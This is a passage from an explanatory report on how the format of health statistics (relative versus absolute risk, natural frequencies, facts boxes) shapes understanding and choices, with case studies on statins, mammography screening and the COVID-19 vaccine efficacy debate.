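Pictures can also make a benefit look bigger. An *icon array* is a grid of small figures, usually 100, with the affected people in a different colour. Suppose a drug cuts a risk from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100. Two full grids show that most people would stay well with or without the drug. If the designer draws only the affected people, ten figures stand next to five, and the drug seems to have halved a large risk. Like a relative risk, such a "numerator-only" picture leaves out the denominator. There is strong evidence that it makes the difference look bigger and strengthens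 people's intention to act. A bar chart has the same effect if its axis is cut short.

Stories also influence people's choices. Benda and colleagues report on two experiments in which people read statistics about two treatments, and some read anecdotes about patients as well. In one, extra stories about a treatment led more people to choose it. In the other, people who read no stories tended to choose the treatment with the best chance of success, and adding stories made that choice less common. Both experiments measured hypothetical choices. Telling readers what most people like them had chosen also swayed them.

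Even without a relative figure, the format of a risk can change how large it feels. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) examined single risks in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. In 16 of 22 findings, people perceived a higher risk or worried more with "1 in 10" than with the same risk in another format, which supports the advice against "1 in x". The researchers also found strong evidence that 10% and 10 in 100 feel the same.

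The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the denominator affects how people see a risk. In one experiment, people worried less about rare side effects when the risk was given out of 100 rather than out of 1,000, but in a similar experiment the denominator made no difference.

Even two complete absolute statements of the same risk can produce different reactions. Suppose a side effect occurs in 10 people in 100 without a drug and 13 in 100 with it. People worry less if they read that 10 in 100 have the problem anyway and the drug adds 3 more than if they read "10 in 100" and "13 in 100". The evidence for this is moderate and comes from two findings. The calmer version separates the drug's own contribution from the background risk, but the findings don't show that it produces the right level of concern. Benda and colleagues measured only whether concern rose or fell, and neither review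 includes a standard for how worried a person should be about three extra cases in 100.

The project has much less evidence on trust and action, the outcomes that matter most after a failed warning. Of the 205 findings in Benda and colleagues' paper, four concern trust, and they don't support any conclusion. Most of the findings on action are about intentions. Two of the studies that followed people compared other formats. In one, the choice of graph made no difference to whether patients kept to their medicines or lifestyle changes three months later. In the other, bowel screening within six months was about as common among people who had read numbers as among those who had read words.

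In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) checked the project's results against 35 recommendations for writers of patient decision aids. The evidence contradicted none of them and strongly supported several, including the warnings about relative figures and "1 in x", but it was incomplete for many others.

### Choices that fit people's values

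A persuasive format is not necessarily bad, since more people should perhaps take a drug that is worth taking. It is harder to tell whether a format helps people choose in line with what they care about. Three trials have tested this with statins, which lower cholesterol, or with an unnamed drug that has similar effects.

The largest experiment, reported in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009), was an internet trial with 2,978 adults, mostly from North America and Norway. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that their doctor had offered them a daily pill costing $50 a month. Before seeing any figures, they rated from 0 to 100 how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay the money and to take a pill every day. The researchers subtracted the second and third scores from the first,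 so a high result meant that avoiding heart disease mattered much more to the person than the cost and the nuisance.

Each participant then saw one of six descriptions of the same benefit. The ten-year risk of heart disease was 6%, and statins cut it by 30%, to 4.2%. The ARR was therefore 1.8 percentage points and the NNT about 56. Of those who read the relative figure, 74% decided to take the drug, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that read an absolute one. The table shows the shares of people with different values who would take the drug, as predicted by the researchers' model.

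| Heart disease compared with the cost and daily pill together | Relative figure | Absolute figures |
|---|---|---|
| About equally bad | 66% | 46% |
| Worse by 31 points | 76% | 55% |
| Worse by 60 points | 84% | 63% |

In every group, including the one shown the relative figure, people who cared more about heart disease were more likely to choose the drug. But the relative figure raised the share choosing it by about 20 percentage points at every level of concern, even among people with the least reason to want it. *Making the “Right” Health Care Decisions*, an editorial published with the trial, warned that such persuasive presentations can undermine the principle of helping patients choose by their own values.

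The trial can't show whether the relative figure led too many people to take the drug or the absolute figures led too few. The score ranks people but doesn't show the point at which taking a statin becomes the right choice. The results would look the same if a benefit of 1.8 points sounded small enough to put off some people who would have been glad of the drug.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to which format to use. In an earlier pilot with 770 people, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2008, *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*) found that 51% preferred the relative figure to the other five formats, although it was the only one that pushed people towards the drug whatever their values. In the main trial, 30% preferred the relative figure and 31% preferred plain counts of people (natural frequencies). Of those who had read the counts, 86%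 said they understood them well, compared with 73% for the absolute risk reduction (ARR), but the researchers didn't test whether people had understood correctly.

In the third trial, *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) interviewed 1,169 people aged 40 to 59 in the Danish city of Odense. Each person heard about the benefit of a drug against heart attacks in one format and said whether they would take it. They then saw the benefit in all the formats at once, with a picture, and answered again. Unlike the first two trials, this one defined the best single format as the one after which people changed their minds least.

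By that measure, 94% of those who started with the ARR kept their first answer, as did 91% with the RRR and 89% with the NNT, differences small enough to be due to chance. The relative figure again drew more people at first, but only by 73% to 67%. After receiving the full information, both groups were at 67%.

This is the best result for absolute figures in the three trials, but it is modest. The benchmark has problems, since people can see every format at once without understanding them, and the researchers were unsure how well people had understood. The respondents also paid little attention to how well the drug worked. Among those who began with the ARR, 60% accepted the drug when its benefit was 2 percentage points and 67% when it was 10 points.

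### Objections to absolute figures

A relative effect carries over better from one population to another, as Zaitoon and colleagues argue. A writer can still publish the absolute result by multiplying the relative effect by a baseline risk, as the statin researchers did.

Readers given a relative risk reduction and a baseline risk are unlikely to work out the absolute benefit themselves. Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, gave 95 Italian hospital doctors the results of an invented trial in which a drug cut deaths from 7.8% to 6.3%. Doctors who read these figures rated the drug's effectiveness at 1.22 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who read only that deaths fell by about a fifth rated it at 2.07. A third group read the relative figure and the 7.8% baseline, enough to calculate the absolute benefit, and rated the drug at 2.24, so adding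 the baseline had no detectable effect.

Writers for a mass audience must also decide whose baseline to use. The 19 in 100 in the mushroom story came from the people in the Singapore study. It may be far too high for a much younger British reader, even if the 50% holds, but Farmer and colleagues counted it as the right answer. A careful article might give separate figures for readers aged 50 and 75.

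The NNT is an absolute measure, but in the Cochrane review people understood it much less well than either of the other two formats. Cochrane found it about as persuasive as the ARR, whereas in six of the seven findings that Benda and colleagues collected, it prompted weaker intentions than most other formats. The poor understanding is a reason to keep the NNT out of patient leaflets, but not a reason to avoid a pair of counts such as 6 in 100 and 4 in 100.

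A third objection is that critics of relative figures mistake persuasion for error. Being more impressed by a 50% reduction than by a 5-point reduction doesn't prove that someone has misunderstood the benefit, and being unimpressed by 5 points doesn't prove that they have understood it. Relative figures may even be better for one task. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found weak evidence that people are better at picking the most effective of several treatments when they see relative reductions than when they see percentage-point differences or NNTs. Farmer and colleagues accept that a relative figure can suit a rare but severe danger that people can easily avoid, and give seat belts as an example.

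The objection is sound, and it limits what the persuasion experiments can prove. A relative reduction leaves out the actual size of the benefit and how it compares with the harms, and the argument for absolute figures has to start there. The comprehension studies help to choose among the absolute formats. In four of five findings, people calculated better with counts out of a fixed number, such as 25 in 100, than with percentages or "1 in 4". The fifth, from a small study, showed no difference between counts and percentages. Benda and colleagues add that doing the sums for the reader is better still.

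### What numeracy changes

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities, protects people from some effects of wording. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, gave 108 students an 11-question numeracy test and a set of problems. In one, a disease threatens 600 people, and a programme is described as either saving 200 or leaving 400 to die, which is the same outcome. On a scale from −3 to 3, students with lower test scores rated such options at 0.73 in the positive wording and −0.54 in the negative. The best scorers rated them at 0.35 and −0.05, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Peters and Levin think that numerate people convert one wording into the other. However, when the students had to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, the wording swayed the high scorers too.

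Readers can turn "200 saved" into "400 die" by subtracting from the total they are given, but to turn "50% lower" into an absolute figure they need a baseline, which the message may not contain and which they can't work out through skill with numbers. In the BBC experiment, better-educated readers' estimates were no closer to the true baseline than those of others. The Italian doctors, however, had the baseline and still preferred the relative figure.

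The statin trials had mixed findings on numeracy. In the pilot, more numerate people were more likely to decline the drug. In the main trial, numeracy made only a minor difference to the results. But 71% of its participants answered both numeracy questions correctly and only 5% got both wrong, so it provides little evidence about people who struggle most with numbers.

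## Breast cancer screening: what patients and doctors take the figures to mean

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every two or three years to women without symptoms, so that doctors can find and treat cancers early. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* notes that patients normally go to a doctor with a complaint, whereas screening programmes approach healthy people, and that the invitation itself implies that they will benefit.

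The drug experiments compared different wordings of one benefit. Screening also involves a test result that people must interpret and harms that few of them expect. The doctors who advise them often misread the figures too.

### A fifth fewer deaths, or one fewer in 1,000

*The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, a 2025 overview of 28 systematic reviews, reports a pooled estimate that screening cut breast cancer deaths by 23% in ten trials of women aged 50 to 69, followed for 3.5 to 18 years. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* (2026) puts the reduction in trials at 18–23%. A leaflet can therefore truthfully state that screening prevents about a fifth of breast cancer deaths.

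The Harding Center for Risk Literacy's *Early detection of breast cancer by mammography screening* (2024) gives the benefit as counts. Out of every 1,000 women aged 50 and over, 5 died of breast cancer within about 11 years without screening, compared with 4 with screening. That is a relative risk reduction of 20% and an absolute risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

There are other honest absolute figures besides one in 1,000. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's draft guideline, *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024), gives estimates from trials and from a computer model. In *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme*, Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026) followed 2.5 million women in England and Wales for up to 33 years. Some counts in the table are calculated from the published ones.

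| Breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women | Age and period | Without screening | With screening | Fewer deaths | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding Center, trials | 50 and over, about 11 years | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Canadian Task Force, trials | 50–59, 10 years | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Canadian Task Force, model | Screening from 50 to 74, lifetime | 28 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 23% |
| Dibden and colleagues, women invited | Invitations from 50 to 70, deaths from 55 to 79 | 21.3 | 15.3 | 6 | 28% |

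The relative reductions differ by less than a factor of two, but the absolute reductions differ by a factor of 13, mostly because the baseline risks differ. Few women die of breast cancer in any ten-year period, but 28 in 1,000 would over a lifetime without screening. Someone who reads "one in 1,000" without the time span may mistake it for the lifetime benefit, which is probably several times larger.

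Researchers disagree about how much the benefit of breast cancer screening grows over time. In *Breast cancer screening pamphlets mislead women* (2014), the psychologist Gigerenzer objected to an Australian leaflet's claim that screening would mean about 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 women over 25 years. He argued that its writers had assumed the ten-year benefit would keep growing, and that the only study to follow women for 25 years, a Canadian trial, had found no reduction in deaths. Dibden and colleagues reply that the Canadian trials may be unreliable because of reports that staff subverted the randomisation. They cite a Swedish trial in which the relative benefit held steady for 29 years while the number of deaths prevented grew, since a slow cancer can take 10 to 25 years to kill.

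The researchers estimate that programmes prevent one death for every 118 to 136 women who attend, or 7 to 8 per 1,000. But the study was not randomised. The programme reached different areas at different times, so the researchers observed the uninvited women around 1990 on average and the invited women around 2005, when treatment was better. The invited women were also older. Deaths were 13% lower among invited women before adjustment for age and period, and 28% lower after it. The evidence for a long-term benefit of several deaths prevented per 1,000 women is stronger than it was in 2014, but the exact size of the benefit depends on that adjustment.

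### Mismatched framing

Suppose women read in a leaflet that screening cuts their risk of dying from breast cancer by 20%, and that 5 in 1,000 women have an unnecessary operation. Both statements fit the Harding Center's figures, but 20% looks far bigger than 5 in 1,000. In the same unit, the figures are 1 death prevented and 5 unnecessary operations per 1,000 women. *Mismatched framing* means giving the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms, which makes the benefit look large and the harm small.

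Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, cite an example from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors. The Task Force reported that sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel through a tube, reduced the risk of death by 59%, and gave the risk of the tube piercing the bowel as about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Mismatched reporting of benefits and harms is common even in leading journals. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* describes a review of studies published in the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* between 2004 and 2006. Of the studies that reported both benefits and harms, a third used different measures for them. Brown and de Barra cite an analysis of cancer screening guidelines that found mismatched reporting in about half.

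There may be an innocent reason for some of this. A woman who never has a mammogram cannot have a false alarm from one, so the baseline is zero and a relative increase cannot be calculated. Writers therefore almost have to give the harms of screening as absolute figures. The benefit has a baseline, so they can give it either way, but a fair comparison requires an absolute figure for the benefit too.

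Many leaflets avoid the problem by leaving numbers out. *Systematic evaluation of written health information on PSA based screening in Germany* examined 14 leaflets and booklets on a blood test for prostate cancer. Only six gave any figure for the benefit, four in absolute terms and two in relative terms. Gigerenzer found the same omission in American leaflets on mammography, while leaflets from Wales and New Zealand gave reductions of 35% and 33% with no baseline. He reports that German organisations had removed relative figures from their literature by about 2010, after public criticism from the Harding Center, which he directed.

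### What a positive mammogram means

A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious wants to know how likely it is that she has cancer. The answer depends on three numbers, for which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) uses the following values:

- The *prevalence* is 1%: one woman in 100 at screening has breast cancer.
- The *sensitivity* is 90%: of the women with cancer, 90% get a positive result.
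- The *false positive rate* is 9%: of the women without cancer, 9% get a positive result anyway.

If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09), or about 9%. Many people guess about 90%, because they confuse that chance with the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive.

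*Natural frequencies* make the same calculation much easier. They are linked counts from one population that show how many people with and without a disease test positive:

1. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of them test positive.
2. The other 990 do not have it, but about 89 of them also test positive.
3. So 98 women test positive, and 9 of those 98 have cancer.

The false alarms outnumber the cancers because far more women are healthy than have cancer. This is hard to see from the percentages because the 90% refers to women with cancer and the 9% to women without it. *Simple tools for understanding risks* explains that the counts all refer to the same 1,000 women, so readers don't have to switch between groups.

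*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) summarises an experiment in which Gigerenzer tested 160 gynaecologists on a problem of this kind. When given percentages, 21% worked out the right answer. After they had learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?* reports a similar experiment on a bowel cancer test. Experienced doctors who saw percentages put the chance of cancer after a positive result anywhere from 1% to 99%, with most guesses around 50%. Most of those who saw counts gave the right answer, below 10%.

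Counts help less when people have had no training. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities, so about three quarters still failed even with natural frequencies. The Cochrane reviewers also found that people understood test results better as natural frequencies, with a standardised mean difference of 0.69 and no difference between professionals and the public. Trevena and colleagues mention the option of doing the calculation for patients and telling them only the chance of disease after a positive result.

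The chance that a recalled woman has cancer varies from programme to programme. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* reports that in Germany in 2011, doctors recalled 8.6% of women after their first screening mammogram but only 3.2% of those who had been screened before. If 1% of the previously screened women had cancer and doctors found 90% of the cases, 9 of every 32 women recalled (28%) would have the disease. The true share is probably lower because earlier rounds have already found some of the cancers, but the 9% in the textbook example does not apply to all screening.

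### Why better survival need not mean fewer deaths

Gigerenzer quotes a guide from the Avon Foundation, a US charity, which gives a five-year survival rate of 97% for breast cancer caught before it spreads. The Conversation's *Understanding risk statistics about breast cancer screening* discusses another US charity, which compared 98% survival for cancers caught early with 23% for those that were not. These survival rates are not evidence that screening works, although they look like powerful arguments for it.

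*Five-year survival* is the share of people diagnosed with a cancer who are alive five years after the diagnosis. *Mortality* is the share of a whole group, diagnosed or not, who die of the cancer in a given period. Screening leads to earlier diagnoses and more of them, so it can raise five-year survival without preventing any deaths.

Earlier diagnosis produces *lead-time bias*. Suppose a woman's cancer will kill her at 70 whatever her doctors do. If she notices a lump at 67, she dies three years after her diagnosis. If a mammogram reveals the cancer at 64, she counts as a five-year survivor, but she still dies at 70 and has spent three more years as a cancer patient.

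Screening finds some cancers that would never cause symptoms because they grow very slowly or not at all. Counting these cancers raises the survival rate without preventing any deaths, an effect called *overdiagnosis bias*. Suppose 100 women have cancers that do cause symptoms and 60 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 60%. If screening also finds harmless cancers in another 50 women, all of whom are alive after five years, the survival rate rises to 73% (110 out of 150), although the same 40 women have died.

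*Can facts trump unconditional trust?* (Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer, 2017) reports a national survey of 412 American primary care doctors. Of these, 76% wrongly believed that better five-year survival among people whose cancer was found by screening proves that the test saves lives. And 47% thought that finding more cancers proves it, although a test could find more cancers by detecting only harmless ones. Younger doctors did no better in *Cancer screening risk literacy of physicians in training* (2019), in which only half could tell from the results of a ten-year trial whether a test had saved lives, and fewer knew that improved survival is not proof.

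Because of this error, these doctors would be equally impressed by a test that saved no lives. The error doesn't show that mammography fails, since the trials that counted deaths found fewer from breast cancer with screening.

### The facts box

A *facts box* is a table of outcomes with and without an intervention, all counted out of the same number of people. The Harding Center's box for mammography covers about 11 years:

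| Of 1,000 women aged 50 and over | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Died of breast cancer | 5 | 4 |
| Died of any type of cancer | 22 | 22 |
| Had a false alarm, with unnecessary further tests or a biopsy | – | 100 |
| Had part or all of a breast removed unnecessarily | – | 5 |

The shared denominator rules out mismatched framing, and counting deaths avoids the problems of survival rates.

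Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American physicians, tested a facts box for medicines in two randomised trials, published in 2009 as *Using a drug facts box to communicate drug benefits and harms*. Participants saw real advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual small print or a facts box in its place. In the trial on heartburn drugs, 70% of those with the box recognised that one drug worked a lot better than the other, compared with 8% of those with the small print. When asked which they would take if both were free, 68% of the box group chose the better drug, against 31% of the small-print group. In the trial on drugs to prevent heart disease, 72% of the box group correctly stated the absolute benefit of a statin, against 9% of the small-print group. The trials show that clear figures can make people more willing to choose the better treatment, but they measured knowledge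 and hypothetical choices about drugs, so they don't show how a facts box would affect attendance at screening.

A fact box can also make disputed figures look settled. The Canadian Task Force estimates that over ten years, about 366 of every 1,000 women who start screening in their fifties will have extra tests that find no cancer, and 46 of those women will have a biopsy. That is more than three times as many false alarms as the Harding Center reports. But the Canadian estimate for overdiagnosis is lower, at about 2 women in 1,000, compared with the 5 unnecessary operations in the box.

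The row for all cancers is the hardest to interpret. Gigerenzer concludes from the equal totals that screening saves no lives. He prefers total cancer deaths as a measure because doctors can't always tell which cancer killed a patient. But the box rounds to whole women, so 22 deaths in each group could hide a difference of less than one in 1,000. For women in their fifties, the Canadian Task Force estimates 0.31 fewer deaths per 1,000 from all causes over ten years, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.61. That range is compatible with no benefit and with the 0.5 fewer breast cancer deaths that the same trials suggest, so the trials cannot settle whether screening saves lives.

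### What people expect, and what they choose

Most people expect much more from screening than any of these figures support. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a survey of 10,228 people in nine European countries, in which 92% of the women either overestimated the reduction in breast cancer deaths by a factor of 10 to 200 or did not know it. Gigerenzer adds that women who often consulted doctors and health pamphlets were slightly worse informed, and that Russian women, who saw fewer pamphlets, gave the most realistic answers. In a separate survey of about 1,900 German women who regularly attended screening, more than 30% believed that it can prevent breast cancer, when it can only detect it.

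The 92% includes both women who did not know the benefit and women who overestimated it, with one in 1,000 taken as the correct answer. A woman who answered "10 in 1,000" overestimated the ten-year benefit tenfold, but her answer is close to Dibden and colleagues' estimate for 20 years. An answer of 200 in 1,000 is wrong over any period, since only 28 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer without screening.

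Figures can correct these beliefs. Trevena and colleagues report that decision aids for screening and other tests clearly improved how accurately people judged the risks in four of the five trials that measured this.

The effect on people's choices is less certain. Wegwarth and colleagues interviewed 897 German adults about an unnamed cancer test, modelled on mammography. Half read information like that in real leaflets, with a relative risk reduction, five-year survival rates and no harms. The others read absolute figures for benefits and harms. In the leaflet group, 63.3% said they would have the test, compared with 53.8% in the other group. Telling people the test would cost them €200 lowered acceptance by about the same amount.

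The researchers then asked people to imagine their own doctor recommending for or against the test without giving any numbers. Among those whose choice the doctor contradicted, 33.1% of the leaflet group switched to the doctor's recommendation, compared with 16.0% of the group given full figures. The full figures made people more independent of the doctor's advice, whether it was for or against the test.

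The experiment can't show which difference mattered, because the two versions differed in format, in the survival rates and in whether they mentioned harms. It also recorded intentions, and its sample included men and people in their twenties. In the two bowel cancer screening trials, better information lowered uptake in Australia but not in Germany.

### When informed people decline

If uptake does fall, the Canadian Task Force would not necessarily see that as a failure. In its draft, it describes screening as a personal choice, asks doctors to give the benefits and harms in absolute numbers, and proposes that programmes use the number of women able to make an informed decision as a measure of quality. On this view, a woman who understands the figures and declines screening to avoid the risk of an unnecessary operation has made a good decision, and a programme would fail her by hiding that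 risk to get her to attend.

The public health objection is that small individual benefits add up. Brown and de Barra quote the National Health Service's claim that breast screening saves around 1,300 lives a year in the UK. They point out that a woman cannot learn her own chances from this figure, though it may be useful to a policy maker. If a programme invited 100,000 women and full information lowered attendance by 10 percentage points, as in Wegwarth and colleagues' interviews, 10,000 fewer women would attend. Dibden and colleagues' estimate implies about 75 to 85 more deaths from breast cancer among those women over 20 years. The Harding Center's figures imply 10 more deaths over 11 years, but also 1,000 fewer false alarms and 50 fewer unnecessary operations.

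Even the higher estimate doesn't justify leaving out the harms, because the women invited to screening are the ones who bear them. The argument for persuasion is stronger for vaccines that also protect other people. Brown and de Barra argue that public health messages should be honest unless there is good reason otherwise, and that communicators should be clear about harms people can't easily foresee, even if fewer people then take part.

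Some critics dispute the figures rather than the principle of informing people. After the Canadian draft suggested no routine screening for women in their forties, cancer clinicians and researchers wrote in The Conversation that it relied on outdated evidence and would lead to incurable cancers that screening might have prevented. The trials suggest 0.27 fewer deaths per 1,000 women in this age group over ten years, and the observational studies suggest 0.8 to 0.9 fewer. The draft offers a mammogram to any woman in her forties who wants one after hearing the benefits and harms, so her decision may depend on which estimate she hears. The University of Oxford expects the first report on deaths from AgeX, a large English screening trial, in 2027 or 2028.

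## COVID-19 vaccine efficacy: 95% or 0.84%

In November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their COVID-19 vaccine was 95% effective. By May 2021, thousands of people on Instagram had liked a post claiming that the real figure was 0.84%. Both numbers come from the same trial and both are correct. The 95% is the *vaccine efficacy*, or relative risk reduction (RRR), and 0.84 is the absolute risk reduction (ARR) in percentage points. Many people drew the wrong conclusion from the second figure because it was given without a time span.

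### Eight cases against 162

The researchers randomly assigned more than 43,000 people to two injections of either the vaccine or salt water. The main analysis covered the 18,198 people in the vaccine group and 18,325 in the placebo group who had received both doses and showed no sign of an earlier infection. According to the FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Emergency Use Authorization Review Memorandum*, the researchers counted cases from seven days after the second dose until 14 November 2020. In that time, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with confirmed COVID-19.

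- Baseline risk = 162 ÷ 18,325 = 0.884%
- Risk with the vaccine = 8 ÷ 18,198 = 0.044%
- ARR = 0.884% − 0.044% = 0.84 percentage points
- RRR, or vaccine efficacy = 0.84 ÷ 0.884 = 95%
- NNT = 1 ÷ 0.0084 = 119

The margin of error for the efficacy ran from 90.3% to 97.6%. *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness*, a 2022 article that does the same calculations, describes the ARR as "surprisingly low", although it could hardly have been higher. Only 0.88% of the placebo group fell ill, so even a vaccine that prevented every case would have had an ARR of 0.88 percentage points and an NNT of 113.

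### Why the absolute figure was so small

According to the FDA's memorandum, researchers watched for cases among the 17,511 people in the placebo group for a total of 2,222 person-years, or about 46 days each. The 0.84-point reduction in risk is therefore the benefit over six and a half weeks, at the rate the virus was spreading around the trial's participants in the second half of 2020. If people in the placebo group had kept falling ill at the same rate for a year, about 7% of them would have had COVID-19. The table applies the 95% efficacy to that risk and to two higher ones.

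| Risk of illness without the vaccine | Risk with the vaccine | ARR | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88% (the trial, about 46 days) | 0.04% | 0.84 points | 119 |
| 7% (a year at the trial's rate) | 0.35% | 6.7 points | 15 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points | 11 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 47.5 points | 2 |

The two measures can move in opposite directions within the same trial. Counting from the first dose instead of a week after the second gives 50 cases in the vaccine group and 275 in the placebo group, out of nearly 21,700 people in each. Efficacy drops from 95% to 82% because the count now includes the weeks before the vaccine had taken full effect, but the ARR rises from 0.84 to 1.04 points because a longer count picks up more cases. A reader who judged the vaccine by its ARR would wrongly conclude that it worked better over the longer period.

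The table assumes that efficacy stays at 95%, but it fell. In its *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Frequently Asked Questions*, the FDA reported that during the Delta wave of July and August 2021, participants vaccinated earlier caught COVID-19 more often than those vaccinated later. It put the loss of efficacy at a modest 1 to 5 percent. The Omicron variant later reduced protection much further. Someone working out their benefit over several years would have to lower the 95% as well as raise the baseline risk.

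### From a journal comment to Instagram

Researchers were the first to call for absolute figures. Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, pointed out in November 2020 that the ARR appeared to be below 1%. Brown (2021), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Clinical Trials*, called its absence from the published reports a form of bias. He noted that the FDA, in its own guide to risk communication, tells writers to give absolute risks as well as relative ones. In April 2021 Piero Olliaro and two colleagues made a similar case in a comment in *The Lancet Microbe* and listed the ARRs from the trials of several vaccines.

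Their list soon reached social media. An Instagram post of 26 May wrongly presented the comment as a peer-reviewed study and said the Pfizer vaccine had gone "from 95% down to 0.84% effective". One of the comment's authors told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the post misinterpreted it. Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines are very effective* examined another post, which listed the ARRs of four vaccines and concluded that they offered "basically NO prevention". Reuters' *Why Relative Risk Reduction, not Absolute Risk Reduction, is most often used* rated the argument misleading because the two measures complement each other.

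The argument continued after the fact-checks. In July 2023 an American doctor was still claiming that the vaccine had only ever been 0.86% effective, as Atkinson (2023) reported in *Pfizer vaccine claim misleads on efficacy measures*. Quinn, Bagus and colleagues (2026), a group of vaccine critics, repeated the point in a toxicology journal. In *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, they describe the Pfizer vaccine's absolute risk reduction, which they put at 0.7%, as "a very marginal gain".

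Their figure is lower than 0.84 because, like Brown, they divide the cases by everyone who enrolled, about 21,700 people in each group, including people whose illnesses could not have counted, such as those who had already had the virus. The difference is small, but even the "true" absolute figure depends on the choice of denominator.

Quinn and colleagues also give the case counts for four other vaccines, from which the first and last columns of figures below are calculated.

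| Vaccine | Baseline risk in its trial | RRR | ARR in its trial | ARR at a baseline risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 0.75% | 95% | 0.71 points | 9.5 points |
| Moderna | 1.22% | 94% | 1.14 points | 9.4 points |
| Sputnik V | 1.13% | 91% | 1.04 points | 9.1 points |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 1.73% | 70% | 1.22 points | 7.0 points |
| Johnson & Johnson | 1.77% | 67% | 1.18 points | 6.7 points |

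In the vaccines' own trials, AstraZeneca's had the highest absolute risk reduction (ARR) and Pfizer's the lowest, mainly because more people were catching the virus where and when AstraZeneca ran its trial. At the same baseline risk, the order almost reverses. The relative figures allow a much fairer comparison, although different variants were circulating during the trials and each trial defined a case differently. Brown's article similarly gives a higher ARR for flu vaccines (1.4 percentage points), which prevented about 61% of cases, than for Pfizer's vaccine (0.7 points), which prevented 95%.

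Correia and Matias (2021), replying to the *Lancet Microbe* comment in *COVID-19 vaccines*, objected to this kind of comparison. Like Zaitoon and colleagues, they advised doctors to apply the relative reduction to each patient's baseline risk. But they overstated their case when they called the relative reduction an intrinsic property of a treatment. Their examples were statins, aspirin and blood pressure drugs, whose targets do not mutate as a virus does.

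### Which parts of the argument hold

The critics were right about the reporting. The companies and the FDA led with the relative figure, and the FDA's public Q&A page does not state the ARR. According to Brown, the *New England Journal of Medicine* reports of the Pfizer and Moderna trials did not state it either. The 0.84-point figure is also correct for the Pfizer trial.

The charge of deception is much weaker. The FDA's page gives the size of both groups and the number of cases in each beside the words "95 percent effective", so anyone could have calculated the ARR. The experiment with Italian doctors suggests that few readers would have done so. The FDA could have done the calculation for them by stating that, over about six weeks, 88 of every 10,000 people on placebo fell ill, compared with 4 of every 10,000 vaccinated people.

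Treating the ARR as a corrected version of the efficacy is a mistake. If the efficacy were 0.84%, the vaccine would have prevented fewer than one case in 100, and the vaccine group would have had about 160 cases instead of 8. The post that told readers the vaccine would "reduce your chance" by 0.8% made this mistake by turning percentage points into percent. Brown (2022), in *Relative risk reduction*, goes to the opposite extreme from the headlines and calls the relative figure a "misinformative measure". But that figure is needed to apply the result of a 46-day trial to a different place or a longer period.

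A more serious version of the critics' argument is that whether vaccination is worthwhile for a particular person depends on the absolute benefit, and for a healthy young adult the absolute benefit against severe illness may be small even over a year. That is a good reason to want absolute figures by age and state of health, but the average ARR from a 2020 trial is a poor substitute for them. It is also a poor figure to compare with the side effects, because most of those appear within days of the injection, so a trial of a few weeks is long enough to detect them, while the benefit keeps accumulating for as long as the protection lasts. The ARR also leaves out anyone the participants might have infected.

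The main analysis also had too few severe cases to show much about severe illness. From a week after the second dose, one participant in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group became severely ill, and the margin of error ran from a large benefit to a large harm. Counting from the first dose, there was one severe case in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group, which the FDA took as a sign of protection.

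### What "95% effective" does not mean

"95% effective" means that for every 100 cases that would have occurred without the vaccine, 5 still occurred with it. The most natural misreading is that 5% of vaccinated people will fall ill. In that case, about 910 of the 18,198 vaccinated participants would have had COVID-19, but only 8 did. The vaccine would also have been worse than nothing, because fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill.

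Another reading is that the vaccine protects 95 people in 100 completely and does nothing for the other five. The case counts are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the vaccine cut everyone's risk by 95% at each exposure to the virus. The difference matters to people who are exposed repeatedly, such as nurses, because in the second case they would all face a small risk each time, instead of most being fully protected and a few not at all.

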